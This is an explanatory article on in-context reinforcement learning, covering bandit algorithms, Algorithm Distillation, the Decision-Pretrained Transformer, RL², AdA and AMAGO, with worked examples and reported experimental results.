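# In-context reinforcement learning: how language models learn from rewards in the prompt

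## What is in-context reinforcement learning?

A model does in-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) when it gets better at a decision task by using experience in its input, without any change to its weights. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a neural network turns an input into an output. In ICRL, the model takes an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and has both in its input when it next acts. It has learned in context if this record leads it to make better choices.

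Models usually learn from scores by adjusting their weights as experience comes in. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that choosing an action takes one forward pass, a single calculation from input to output, whereas adjusting the weights usually also takes a backward pass, which needs a lot of memory and computation for a large network. A model that learns from its input alone avoids the backward pass and can keep adapting to new tasks after training ends.

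### Rewards, policies and episodes

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the system that acts) learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called the reward, that it receives after acting. The agent is never shown the correct action, so the rewards from many attempts are its only evidence about which actions are worth repeating.

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in state s. One complete attempt at the task is an episode, and its sequence of observations, actions and rewards is a trajectory. The aim is to find a policy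 with the highest expected total reward. Many formulations also include a discount factor between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight.

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang et al., 2022) uses a small task, Dark Room, in which all of these pieces are easy to see. The agent starts in the middle of a 9 × 9 grid and has 20 steps per episode. At each step it moves in one of four directions or stays still. One square is the goal and gives a reward of 1. The agent observes its own coordinates but not the goal's, so the reward is its only clue to where the goal is. Because the goal's location is hidden, the task is technically a partially observable MDP. The agent cannot cover all 81 squares in 20 steps, so the search may take several episodes. An agent that forgets each episode when it ends must restart the search every time, whereas one that retains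 its earlier trajectories can skip the squares it has already visited and, once it has found the goal, go straight there.

The same terms apply to text. For coding problems, *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem description as the state, a complete program as a single action, and the share of unit tests the program passes as the reward, so each episode lasts exactly one action. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) uses smaller actions. Each action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and the state is all the text so far.

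### A choice between two options

A bandit is an MDP with only one state. The agent picks one of several options each round, receives a reward, and faces the same options again. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. The remaining difficulty is balancing exploration (trying options to learn about them) against exploitation (choosing the option that looks best so far).

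Suppose option A has given a reward of 1 in three of four tries, and option B has given no reward in its only try. A greedy rule picks the option with the higher average reward, which is A, at 0.75 against 0. One failure is weak evidence against B, but the greedy rule will never try B again, because B's average stays at 0 until it is tried and A's three rewards keep its average above 0. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, simulated a similar case with three options that succeed with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Over ten thousand runs of a thousand rounds each, the greedy rule did not always settle on the best option, because an early success with a worse option could lead it to keep choosing that one.

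One remedy is to give credit for uncertainty. The rule UCB1, from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, tries every option once and from then on picks the option with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of tries so far and n is the number of tries of that option. The second term reflects how far the true average could plausibly lie above the observed one. It shrinks as an option accumulates tries and creeps upward while the option sits unused. Here t is 5. Option A scores 0.75 + √(2 ln 5 / 4), which is 1.65, and option B scores 0 + √(2 ln 5 / 1), which is 1.79. UCB1 picks B. (A score above 1 cannot be a payout rate; the scores serve only to rank the options.)

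Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 proposal for clinical trials, explores by chance instead. It draws a random guess about the task from its current beliefs and takes the action that is best under that guess. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a version for rewards of 0 or 1. The belief about the success rate of an option with S successes and F failures is the distribution Beta(S + 1, F + 1), which starts out uniform between 0 and 1 and narrows as tries accumulate. Option A therefore has Beta(4, 2) and option B has Beta(1, 2). A draw for B exceeds any given value x with probability (1 − x)², and averaging that over the possible draws for A gives 1/7, so Thompson sampling picks B one time in seven. Russo and colleagues explain that this is also the probability, given the record, that B is the better option, so the rule explores options that might turn out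 to be better.

Regret measures how well such a rule does by the expected reward lost from not choosing the best option every time. If the true payout rates are 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B, each try of A adds 0.2 to regret and each try of B adds nothing. After four tries of A, regret is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. It is no lower because A happened to pay out three times instead of the expected two. Under the greedy rule, regret keeps growing by 0.2 a round and reaches 19.8 after 100 rounds. Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1's regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that growth of this order is the best any policy can achieve in the long run.

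If the agent tries B once more and gets a reward, the probability that Thompson sampling picks B on the following round rises from 1/7 to 2/7. If B fails again, the probability drops to 1/14. In both cases, the agent's behaviour changes only because its record is one line longer, since the formula applied to that record stays the same.

### Why behaviour can change when the weights cannot

A neural network with fixed weights is also a fixed formula with a variable input. ICRL rests on this. It replaces the policy π(a | s) with

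π_θ(a | s, C), with θ fixed,

where θ stands for the weights and C for the context: everything the model receives as input when it chooses an action, including the record of past attempts. (The notation lists the current state s separately only for clarity.) After each action or episode the new experience joins C, and the same θ then maps a different input to different action probabilities. Laskin and colleagues put the point in a definition. A policy that conditions on a history long enough to span learning is itself an algorithm, because a learning algorithm, too, takes past observations, actions and rewards and produces the next action.

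What a longer context can add is information about which task the model faces. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, express this in Bayesian terms. Let ξ stand for the hidden facts of the task, such as the position of the goal or the payout rates of two options. Before any experience there is a prior p(ξ), and each recorded step multiplies it by the probability of that step if ξ were true:

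p(ξ | C) ∝ p(ξ) × the product, over recorded steps, of p_ξ(next observation, reward | observation, action).

An ideal policy averages the best behaviour for each possible ξ, weighted by these probabilities. In the two-option example, the prior for each option is uniform, and the five tries update it to Beta(4, 2) for one and Beta(1, 2) for the other. In a network, training stores something like the prior in the weights, and C provides the evidence. The network need not represent the probabilities explicitly, but Run and Ding hold that successful ICRL requires some computation with the same effect.

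This account also implies limits. Extra context helps only if it is relevant to the current task, a condition stated by Moeini and colleagues, who call the effect "in-context improvement". The context also has a maximum length, so a long task will force some of its contents out. And a network may ignore the record, in which case no amount of experience will change its choices.

The surveys differ on what would count as proof. Moeini and colleagues define ICRL as a process inside the network, in which the forward pass carries out some reinforcement learning algorithm and in-context improvement follows from that. Run and Ding define it by behaviour. Their test pairs the same observation with two different contexts and checks whether the policy moves in the direction each context supports. For the bandit above, an experimenter could present the record once unchanged and once with the labels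 A and B exchanged. A model that prefers A equally both times is not using the record. If its preference does change, the change must also raise the expected reward. The behavioural definition is more practical because it applies to commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. It is also more permissive, because a model could pass by recognising a familiar task and repeating what worked there. Moeini and colleagues report a hypothesis that the early systems operated this way.

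### What the term leaves out

ICRL is most closely related to ordinary in-context learning. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines that as learning a task from a few demonstrations in the prompt, each pairing an input x with its correct output y, again without any update to the weights. Each demonstration includes the right answer, whereas a reward only grades one attempt and doesn't show whether an untried attempt would have done better. Somebody else also chooses the demonstrations, while in ICRL the agent's own actions determine what it can learn from, and a bad action can leave it with too little evidence, as the greedy rule shows. Song and colleagues see a practical advantage in ICRL because expert demonstrations are hard to supply in quantity while a model is in use, whereas a model can generate its own attempts and needs only a score for each.

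Weight-updating reinforcement learning uses the same kind of evidence as ICRL but stores what it learns in the model's weights instead of the context. A typical update is θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), where θ is the current weights, L is a loss computed from recent experience, ∇L is its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and α is the step size. Laskin and colleagues call the two kinds of learning "in-weights" and "in-context". Clearing the context erases anything the model has learned only there, while learning stored in the weights persists. A system can also do both. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares language-model agents that keep past tasks in context and freeze all weights with hybrids that use the same context but also update weights.

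Imitating an expert is harder to classify, because an expert demonstration in the prompt also changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Laskin and colleagues don't count it as in-context reinforcement learning. Their example is Gato, which performs many tasks but needs an expert demonstration in its prompt to adapt to a new one, and does not improve through trial and error. Moeini and colleagues use "reinforcement learning" broadly enough to include imitation, but they also note that methods that depend on expert prompts don't work when given only the agent's own mediocre attempts. The stricter usage is more informative because it separates copying a good example from improving on a poor one, and only the latter needs rewards.

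Some papers use the term "in-context reinforcement learning" for methods that don't fit the definition above. Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, train language models to call tools such as search engines. They start with a few worked examples of tool use in the training prompts and reduce the number in stages to zero, while a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the weights according to the reward. The examples are a temporary aid to weight training, and the finished model works without them.

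### Origin and the two lines of work

The idea predates the term "in-context reinforcement learning". In 2016, two groups trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary of it forward in their internal activity. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, both used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a network across many related tasks, giving it its own last action and the resulting reward as inputs. Wang and colleagues adapted a 2001 design by Hochreiter and colleagues, in which the extra input was the correct answer to the previous question. With a reward in place of the answer, the network learned by trial and error instead of from labels. After training, the weights stayed fixed, and the network learned each new task through changes in its internal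 activity. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the input, performance on their bandit tasks fell to chance.

Laskin and colleagues gave the field its current name in 2022. They used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, which can draw directly on any part of a long input. They trained it to predict the actions in recorded learning histories, which are the trajectories an agent produces over its whole training, as it goes from playing poorly to playing well.

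Research has since followed two lines. One continues to build specialized decision models, mostly small networks trained from scratch for games and simulated control. Their developers choose the training tasks and the format of the record so that the models will learn from context, using either supervised pretraining (predicting recorded actions) or reinforcement pretraining (reward across many tasks). The other line takes a general language model and puts its past attempts and scores into the prompt. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) did this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandits, giving the task description and the full history of choices and rewards as text. Song and colleagues extended the approach to puzzles, creative writing, simulated science experiments and competition mathematics. Kwon and colleagues use the term direct ICRL for the simplest form, in which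 the prompt holds the raw attempts and their rewards without summaries or reflections.

Evidence about models built for in-context reinforcement learning does not automatically apply to general language models, or vice versa. A purpose-built model has practised learning from rewards in its input thousands of times, and the 2024 bandit study objected that such models are explicitly trained to produce this behaviour. Moeini and colleagues accept the objection for supervised pretraining but reject it for reinforcement pretraining, which rewards good actions without specifying how the network should arrive at them. General language models have had no such targeted practice, so whether they learn from rewards at all is an open and disputed empirical question. Song and colleagues interpret the improvement they observe as reinforcement learning during use. Kwon and colleagues, who found that false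 rewards in the prompt worked nearly as well as true ones, regard direct ICRL as a special case of ordinary in-context learning.

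## How is the ability trained by imitation?

A network that imitates a skilled player normally learns the player's habits but not how to learn new ones. Algorithm Distillation, a method from Laskin and colleagues, avoids this by training the network to imitate agents that are still learning.

### Algorithm Distillation step by step

The procedure begins with ordinary reinforcement learning. Laskin and colleagues drew a task at random, such as a Dark Room with its goal in a particular square, and trained a new agent until it mastered the task. They saved every observation, action and reward in order, then repeated this with another task and another untrained agent. For the grid tasks, they collected 2,000 of these learning histories. They call the algorithm that trains each agent the source algorithm. Here it was A3C, which adjusts a policy network by gradient descent, using experience from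 many copies of the agent running in parallel. In principle, any learning algorithm would work.

A transformer then trains on the saved records. It receives a slice of one history, several episodes long, and at every step in the slice it gives a probability for each possible action, using only what came earlier. Training minimises

L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ),

summed over all histories and all steps t. Here oₜ is the current observation, hₜ₋₁ is the record of observations, actions and rewards before it, and aₜ is the action that the source agent took. The loss is low when the network gave that action a high probability. Rewards enter only as part of the input, so nothing in the formula tells the network to seek them.

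After training, the network starts an unfamiliar task with an empty context and fills it as it acts. Once the context is full, the oldest steps drop out.

The network learns to improve because the agents in its training data improve over time. In a slice from the middle of a Dark Room history, for example, the agent might mostly wander but have twice reached the goal in the top right corner. In the episodes that follow, the source algorithm makes the agent somewhat more likely to head for that corner. A network that predicted the average behaviour in the slice would predict too much wandering and have a higher loss. To lower its loss, the network has to infer the agent's current policy and which moves led to reward, then predict a slightly better policy. On a new task, the context holds the network's own play, so each slightly better episode becomes the starting point for the next.

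Expert data contains no such trend. An agent that already knows the goal takes the direct route in every episode. A model trained on this data predicts best by repeating the route in its context, and no example shows how to search for a goal in an unknown place. Laskin and colleagues tested this with a control called expert distillation, which used the same network and multi-episode contexts but only the trajectories of fully trained agents. In Dark Room, where finding the goal requires exploration, the control model's rewards stayed flat or fell over successive episodes.

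In another Dark Room experiment, they filled both networks' contexts with episodes from various stages of a source agent's training, from nearly random to nearly expert. The network trained on expert data kept playing at about the level of the episodes in its context. The one trained on learning histories improved from every starting level until it played close to optimally, and it got there sooner when the episodes were better. Since both networks had the same design and started with the same episodes, the difference must come from the learning progress in the second network's training data.

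### Performance on new tasks

Laskin and colleagues also tested three harder tasks. One is a 17 × 17 Dark Room that gives a reward only once per episode. In Key-to-Door, the agent has 50 steps to find an invisible key and then an invisible door on a 9 × 9 grid, with a reward of 1 for each. Either object can be in any square, which makes 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks, and the training data covered fewer than 2,000 of them. In Watermaze, the agent must find a hidden platform in a simulated 3D arena, seeing only a first-person image. The platform can be anywhere in the arena, so the number of tasks is unlimited.

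The learning curves, which plot reward against experience on the new task, rose in all four settings. Each curve is an average over five separately trained networks, with 20 test runs each. Laskin and colleagues used RL² as a rough upper bound. Its network interacts with the tasks during training, in this case for a billion steps. Algorithm Distillation learned only from recordings, yet by the end it matched RL² on the grid tasks and came within 13% of it on Watermaze. Expert distillation failed on Watermaze too. It improved slightly on Key-to-Door, where episodes begin in a random square, sometimes beside the key. Algorithm Distillation also worked on bandits whose payoffs reversed the pattern in its training data.

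The network also learned new tasks in far fewer steps than its source algorithm, although the source algorithm eventually reached slightly higher rewards. Part of the gain arises because A3C pools the experience of many parallel agents. Each agent's record therefore shows fast progress for the number of steps it took, and the transformer learns from those individual records. Laskin and colleagues obtained a similar gain with a single agent by thinning the data. They recorded 2,000 episodes on each of 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks and kept every tenth episode, so the network learned to reproduce progress at ten times the original pace. According to Moeini and colleagues, Kirsch and colleagues also found in 2023 that networks improve faster on a new task when their training trajectories show faster improvement.

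This efficiency applies only to the new task. The source algorithm starts each task knowing nothing, whereas the transformer has already trained on thousands of tasks with the same layout and rules. In the thinned experiment, generating the transformer's training data took about four million episodes of ordinary reinforcement learning. The method therefore saves effort overall only if the transformer is later used on very many related tasks.

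The context has to be long enough to show progress. When Laskin and colleagues varied its length on a grid task, the first signs of learning appeared with a context of about one episode, and near-optimal learning required two to four episodes. The network also has to train on many different tasks. Networks trained on 1, 9 or 18 Key-to-Door tasks did not learn new ones in context. Those trained on 37 to 151 tasks learned a little, and the best networks had trained on 1,212 or 2,424. Presumably a network can lower its loss on a few tasks by memorising their solutions, and it begins to rely on the context only when there are too many to memorise.

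### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, kept the idea of predicting actions but changed which action the network predicts. Each training example for their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) has three parts: a set D of recorded interactions with some task, a query state s from the same task, and the optimal action a* in that state. The interactions can come from an expert, a learning algorithm or random play. Training minimises

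−Σ log M_θ(a* | s, Dⱼ),

where M_θ is the network and Dⱼ is the first j interactions in D. Because the sum runs over every j, the network practises choosing an action with almost no evidence as well as with plenty.

In Dark Room, D might be a random walk and a* the move from s towards the goal. If the walk crossed the goal, the network can work out a* exactly. If it did not, the goal could be in any unvisited square, and the correct label differs from one training example to the next. The network then lowers its loss by spreading its probability over the moves that could be right. When the network has to gather its own data, Lee and colleagues draw the action from those probabilities, so it tends to head for places it has not yet ruled out. It therefore explores, although it was trained only to predict a*. They prove that, under idealised assumptions, this amounts to posterior sampling, an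 extension of Thompson sampling to full MDPs.

On bandits with five options, DPT matched the regret of UCB and Thompson sampling over 500 rounds. It can also outperform the algorithm that generated its training contexts. Lee and colleagues built bandits in which the payoffs of different options followed a common linear rule, and generated the contexts with a version of Thompson sampling that ignored the rule. DPT did much better than that version and came close to LinUCB, which is given the options' relevant features. Imitating Thompson sampling's choices could not have produced this result. DPT could surpass them because its training labels were the best actions, regardless of how good the choices in the context were.

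Lee and colleagues used a larger Dark Room, with a 10 × 10 grid and episodes of 100 steps, and tested on 20 goals absent from training. Given a context of random play that had earned an average reward of 1.1, DPT earned 61.5. Algorithm Distillation did worse with the same random contexts because it is trained to play somewhat better than the context, whereas DPT is trained to go directly to the best policy that the evidence supports. When both had to collect their own experience, DPT solved the tasks faster.

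DPT had perfect labels in these tests, so Lee and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison. They trained an agent on each of 80 tasks with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, took the contexts from the agents' records, and used the trained agents' actions as labels. This version of DPT performed as well as the original and still beat Algorithm Distillation trained on the same data. So at least in Dark Room, DPT's advantage over Algorithm Distillation comes from the choice of label.

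The two methods require different data. Algorithm Distillation needs complete, ordered learning histories from agents that improved, across a large number of tasks, but it doesn't need the right answer. DPT can learn from contexts that show no improvement, provided it is given the best action for every query state. An experimenter who has hidden the goal already knows that action, but in most other tasks somebody would first have to find a good policy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, left DPT out of their robotic tests because they had no best-action labels. Training an agent to supply these labels, as Lee and colleagues did with PPO, involves much of the same work as Algorithm Distillation.

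### Training with less data or worse data

The most direct way to reduce the work of collecting learning histories is to fake them. In *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) took one finished policy per task and replaced its action with a random one with probability ε. They lowered ε gradually from 1 to 0, so the record moves from random to competent play, much like a learning agent's history. A transformer trained on these records, as in Algorithm Distillation, learned to find new goals in Dark Room and Key-to-Door.

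The trained network also surpassed the best play in its data. For this test, Zisman and colleagues stopped lowering ε well before 0, so even the best policy in the Dark Room data earned only 6.36 per episode. Perfect play earns about 16, since the average goal is between four and five moves from the centre and pays 1 for each remaining step. The network reached 14.08. Its score rose from 1.0 to 1.74 on Key-to-Door, where the maximum is 2, and from 0.52 to 0.92 on Watermaze.

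This is weaker evidence about learning from poor teachers than it seems, because in the two grid tasks the noise was added to an oracle policy that knew where the goal was. Uniform noise lowers such a policy's reward, but the correct move remains the most common one in the data, so the network can recover it. A teacher with consistently wrong habits would be harder to surpass. The data must also cover the whole task. When Zisman and colleagues weakened the Key-to-Door policy to 15% of the optimum, it reached the door so rarely that the network learned only to fetch the key. The speed of the artificial improvement also mattered. Results were best when ε fell over about 2,000 episodes per goal; a faster decline left too little exploration in the data, and a slower one made the improvement too gradual to detect.

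Later results suggest that artificial histories do not suit every kind of task. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared them with real ones on six types of Minigrid task, in which an agent has to get past walls, lava or locked doors. The methods were nearly equal on the two lava types, but artificial histories did far worse on the other four. In one wall-crossing task, the network trained on them averaged a reward of 0.152 per episode, compared with 0.929 for ordinary Algorithm Distillation.

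Another way to train on less data is to build part of the ability into the network. Transformers that learn from context tend to develop induction heads, components that find an earlier stretch of the input matching the current one and retrieve what came next. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues, 2024) hard-codes the matching step. An added layer compares the last n items with every earlier run of n items and directs attention only to the matches. An agent that retraces its steps across a grid can then look up what happened last time without first learning how. Images never match exactly, so a separate network first converts each one into a short code.

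With this layer, a network came close to optimal play on Key-to-Door after training on 100 goals, using up to 27 times fewer recorded steps than the original experiment. Standard Algorithm Distillation stopped improving at a lower level on the reduced data. The layer also made good training settings easier to find. In Dark Room, Zisman and colleagues found a good configuration after trying about 20 random combinations, while the standard method needed more than 400. Neither network could generalise after training on only ten goals.

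Chen and colleagues left the network alone and selected among the histories. Imitation reproduces a source agent's failures along with its progress, so they score each history for improvement and stability:

improvement = (mean reward + best − worst) / (2 × maximum possible),
stability = 1 − average drop / maximum possible.

All of these refer to total reward per episode, and the average drop includes only episodes that earned less than the one before. Suppose a Dark Room agent averages 10 out of a possible 16, with a best episode of 15, a worst of 1 and an average drop of 2. Its improvement is (10 + 14)/32 = 0.75 and its stability is 1 − 2/16 = 0.875. The chance of keeping a history depends on the sum of these two scores, and ranges from 0 for the lowest-scoring history on that task to 1 for the highest. Sampling continues until the new dataset is as large as the old one, so good histories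 appear several times and the worst never appears.

Across four tasks of the Dark Room type, filtering raised average reward by 8.8% for Algorithm Distillation and 11.9% for DPT. When Chen and colleagues replaced 30% of the source agents with agents that acted at random, the gain for Algorithm Distillation grew to 27.8%. The largest gain, 141%, came when a variant of Algorithm Distillation that also plans ahead controlled a simulated robot arm reaching around a wall. Performance fell slightly in two of the 16 robotic comparisons. Filtering makes a flawed collection more useful, but producing the collection still took 100 training runs for every version of a task.

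Long tasks pose a different problem. A transformer compares each item in its context with all the earlier ones, so doubling the context roughly quadruples the work, and a context of several episodes soon becomes unaffordable. Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, replaced the transformer with Mamba, a state-space model. In its basic form, such a model carries a running summary h from one step to the next:

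hₖ = A hₖ₋₁ + B xₖ, yₖ = C hₖ,

where x is the input, y is the output, and training sets A, B and C. Each new step costs the same however long the history is.

On four simulated robot tasks with episodes of 50 to 200 steps, Mamba outperformed a transformer of similar size, narrowly on two and clearly on the other two. When a simulated cheetah had to discover how fast to run, only a context holding an entire learning history, thinned to one episode in eight, produced effective learning. But a shorter context worked better in the simplest task, reaching for a hidden target.

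All of these methods still train the network to reproduce another agent's actions. Zhang and colleagues add a prediction of value, the total future reward the agent can expect, because they had noticed that Algorithm Distillation was often slow to recover after one unlucky episode in Dark Room. Their network predicts value from everything in its context and writes the estimate into the context beside each reward, so that a single bad result carries less weight. On five of the six Minigrid task types, sharp drops in reward from one episode to the next became rarer. In a task that involves unlocking a door, they fell from 4.9% of episodes to 0.2%.

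Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, dispense with imitation altogether. Their transformer still trains on fixed recordings, but it learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. The training target for each recorded step is

r + max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available there. The recorded action no longer serves as a model to copy. It is only something that was tried, with a known result, so even random play can be informative. On a new task, the network takes the action with the highest estimate given its context.

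This network earned an average reward of 14.46 in Dark Room when trained on random play and 18.29 when trained on expert play. Without its context, the version trained on random play earned 0.38, which confirms that it learned each task from the context. In AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze, it succeeded 35.9% of the time, compared with 27.0% for a transformer trained to imitate the same data. The AntMaze figures should be read with caution because they leave out every checkpoint at which the robot never succeeded, and results varied widely between training runs. The imitating transformer in these comparisons also learned to copy the recorded actions whatever their quality, without DPT's optimal labels.

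The recorded choices used to train this method can be poor, but the guarantees that Lin and colleagues prove require the data to include the actions that a good policy would take. If an action never appears in the data, the network has to guess its value, and the maximum in the training target favours guesses that are too high. Imitation still did better in one setting, Key-to-Door with expert data, where rewards are so rare that they provide little information for estimating values.

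## How is the ability trained by reward?

Reinforcement pretraining doesn't require recordings of agents that are still learning or the right answer to each task, because the network collects its own experience. But the network has to discover by trial and error how to learn from its context, and training can stall or become unstable.

### Two nested loops

RL² is the simplest version. Duan and colleagues draw a task at random, such as a maze with a hidden target, and let a recurrent network play several episodes of it in a row. At each step, the network receives the current state, its last action and reward, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It combines these with its hidden state, a running summary of what has happened so far, to produce a new hidden state and the next action. The hidden state carries over between episodes of the same task and resets when a new task begins.

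Learning therefore happens at two speeds. The inner loop runs within a task, where the weights stay fixed and only the hidden state changes. The outer loop runs across tasks. After a large batch of play, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase

J(θ) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ],

where Rᵢ is the total reward in episode i, n is the number of episodes per task, and the average runs over tasks. (Duan and colleagues also discount later rewards.) Because the weights cannot change between the first episode and the last, the network can improve within a task only by storing something useful in its hidden state. The outer loop favours weights that do so.

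On bandits with ten options and 100 rounds, the trained network earned 83.5 on average, compared with 82.4 for UCB1 and 76.7 for Thompson sampling. In the hardest setting, with 50 options and 500 rounds, it earned 438.9, while the Gittins index, a rule based on the theoretically optimal solution, earned 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, and it matched the rule's score, which showed that the network was capable of a better strategy than the outer loop had found.

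They also trained a network on small mazes that it saw as images, with two episodes per maze. In new mazes, its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. It did not improve further in later episodes. Sometimes the network searched again for a target it had already found. The results also varied greatly with the random starting weights.

### Why exploring early pays, and why it can fail

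Suppose option A pays 0.6 in every episode. Option B pays 1 every time in half of the tasks and nothing in the other half. If only one episode counts, A is better, because B pays 0.5 on average. Over three episodes, always choosing A earns 1.8. The alternative is to try B first, keep it if it pays, and otherwise switch to A. This earns

½ × 3 + ½ × (0 + 0.6 + 0.6) = 2.1.

Finding out about the task early raises the reward in later episodes, so training favors exploration even though the objective has no term for it. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this an implicit need to explore as fast as possible.

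The calculation assumes that the network can already use what it finds, which is not true at the start of training. If it tries B and then chooses at random in the other two episodes, it earns 0.5 + 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.6, less than the 1.8 from always choosing A. The outer loop may then train the network to avoid B before it has learned to use the information B provides.

Sparse rewards make the problem worse. An untrained network wandering through a maze rarely reaches the target, so most of its play provides little training signal for the outer loop. Duan and colleagues note that their agent began without even the basic skills for efficient exploration. Moeini and colleagues describe a remedy from Stadie and colleagues (2019) and Norman and Clune (2023) that counts only the rewards from later episodes. The network would then not be penalized for trying B in the first episode, but this cannot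 help if it never reaches a reward in any episode. Larger systems have needed other remedies.

### AdA: billions of tasks

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes AdA, an agent trained at DeepMind in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world that can generate more than 10⁴⁰ different tasks. The agent sees a first-person image and earns reward only while a stated goal is satisfied, for example when certain objects are close together. Each task also has its own rules, some of them hidden. One rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they come close to each other. The agent has to experiment to learn which combinations help and which lead to a dead end.

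The main single-agent version had 353 million parameters and used a transformer as its memory. It trained for 100 billion steps on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion. It had one to six attempts at each task, and each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds. The outer loop used Muesli, an algorithm that also trains the network to predict rewards, values and its own action probabilities a few steps ahead.

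Extra attempts raised the agent's score on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. Bauer and colleagues also compared the agent with human players on 30 hand-designed tasks, and both improved at a similar pace over successive attempts. The comparison of absolute scores is less reliable because the human players reported lag. The human players also solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that XLand rarely generates.

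Two changes to the training process made this scale possible. First, because most randomly drawn tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, Bauer and colleagues estimated how far it fell short of its potential on each task and trained it on those with the largest shortfall. This worked much better than sampling tasks evenly. Second, they used a small network to help train a large one, because a transformer with 265 million parameters trained from scratch did worse than one with 23 million. For the first four billion steps, they also trained the large network to match the action probabilities of a small one that had already learned by reward, which enabled the large network to overtake the small one.

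Networks trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks also scored higher on new tasks than networks of the same size trained on 200 million, and the larger network gained more from the larger pool. The number of attempts allowed in training limited how long the agent kept learning. Agents trained on up to six attempts stopped improving after about 13 attempts. When Bauer and colleagues raised the maximum to 24 and lengthened the agent's memory to match, it kept adapting over more than 30 minutes of play.

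### AMAGO and AMAGO-2: long memory and uneven rewards

*AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) introduced an open-source agent that trains off-policy, meaning it reuses stored experience from earlier versions of its policy. Off-policy training needs less data, but it had been unstable with long-context transformers. Such agents normally have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates their value, each with its own sequence model. AMAGO uses one transformer for both, which reduces computation enough to make long contexts practical. To keep training stable, Grigsby and colleagues stopped the actor's loss from changing the critic's output layers. Otherwise, training could lower the actor's loss by inflating the critic's estimates instead of improving the choice of actions.

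They also changed the transformer's normalisation and activation functions, because its attention tended to concentrate on a few time steps, which produced extreme internal values. In addition, they trained the actor and critic with several discount factors at once. With a factor of 0.99, rewards more than about 100 steps away hardly count. A factor of 0.999 extends the horizon to about 1,000 steps but is harder to learn. The shorter horizons give the shared transformer a useful signal while it learns the longer one.

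Grigsby and colleagues tuned AMAGO on one task from POPGym, a suite that tests memory and generalisation, and used the same settings on 38 others. Its average score was 0.95, on a scale that runs from the worst earlier result on each task to the best. On the nine tasks that depend most on recall, it scored 0.999, while the leading earlier method scored 0.19. None of more than 120 training runs collapsed, whereas a version without the stabilising changes collapsed on nine of the 39 tasks. But most POPGym tasks test memory within a single episode, so these scores are mainly evidence that the training is stable.

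Key-to-Door is a closer test of in-context learning, and AMAGO reached its final level there several thousand steps sooner than Algorithm Distillation. Grigsby and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objectives. Algorithm Distillation reproduces the pace of improvement in its data, while AMAGO directly maximises the reward it can earn within a given number of steps.

When rewards were sparse, the training process used hindsight relabelling. Suppose the instruction is to visit three places in a maze, and the agent reaches the first but then wanders into the wrong one. The training process rewrites the instruction to include that place and recalculates the rewards, so the failed attempt becomes a successful example of following a different instruction. This was crucial to success in a 30 × 30 maze.

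AMAGO still trained on one kind of task at a time. When a single network learns many different tasks, those with large rewards can dominate training, because a critic usually minimises the squared error of its estimate. A 10% error adds 100² = 10,000 to the loss when the true value is 1,000, but only 0.1² = 0.01 when the true value is 1. *AMAGO-2* (Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues, 2024) replaced this loss with classification. Its critic assigns each value to one of a fixed set of bins, spaced so that the same percentage error adds about the same loss at any scale. The actor imitates stored actions that the critic rates above the current policy's average, and gives them equal weight however far above the average they are.

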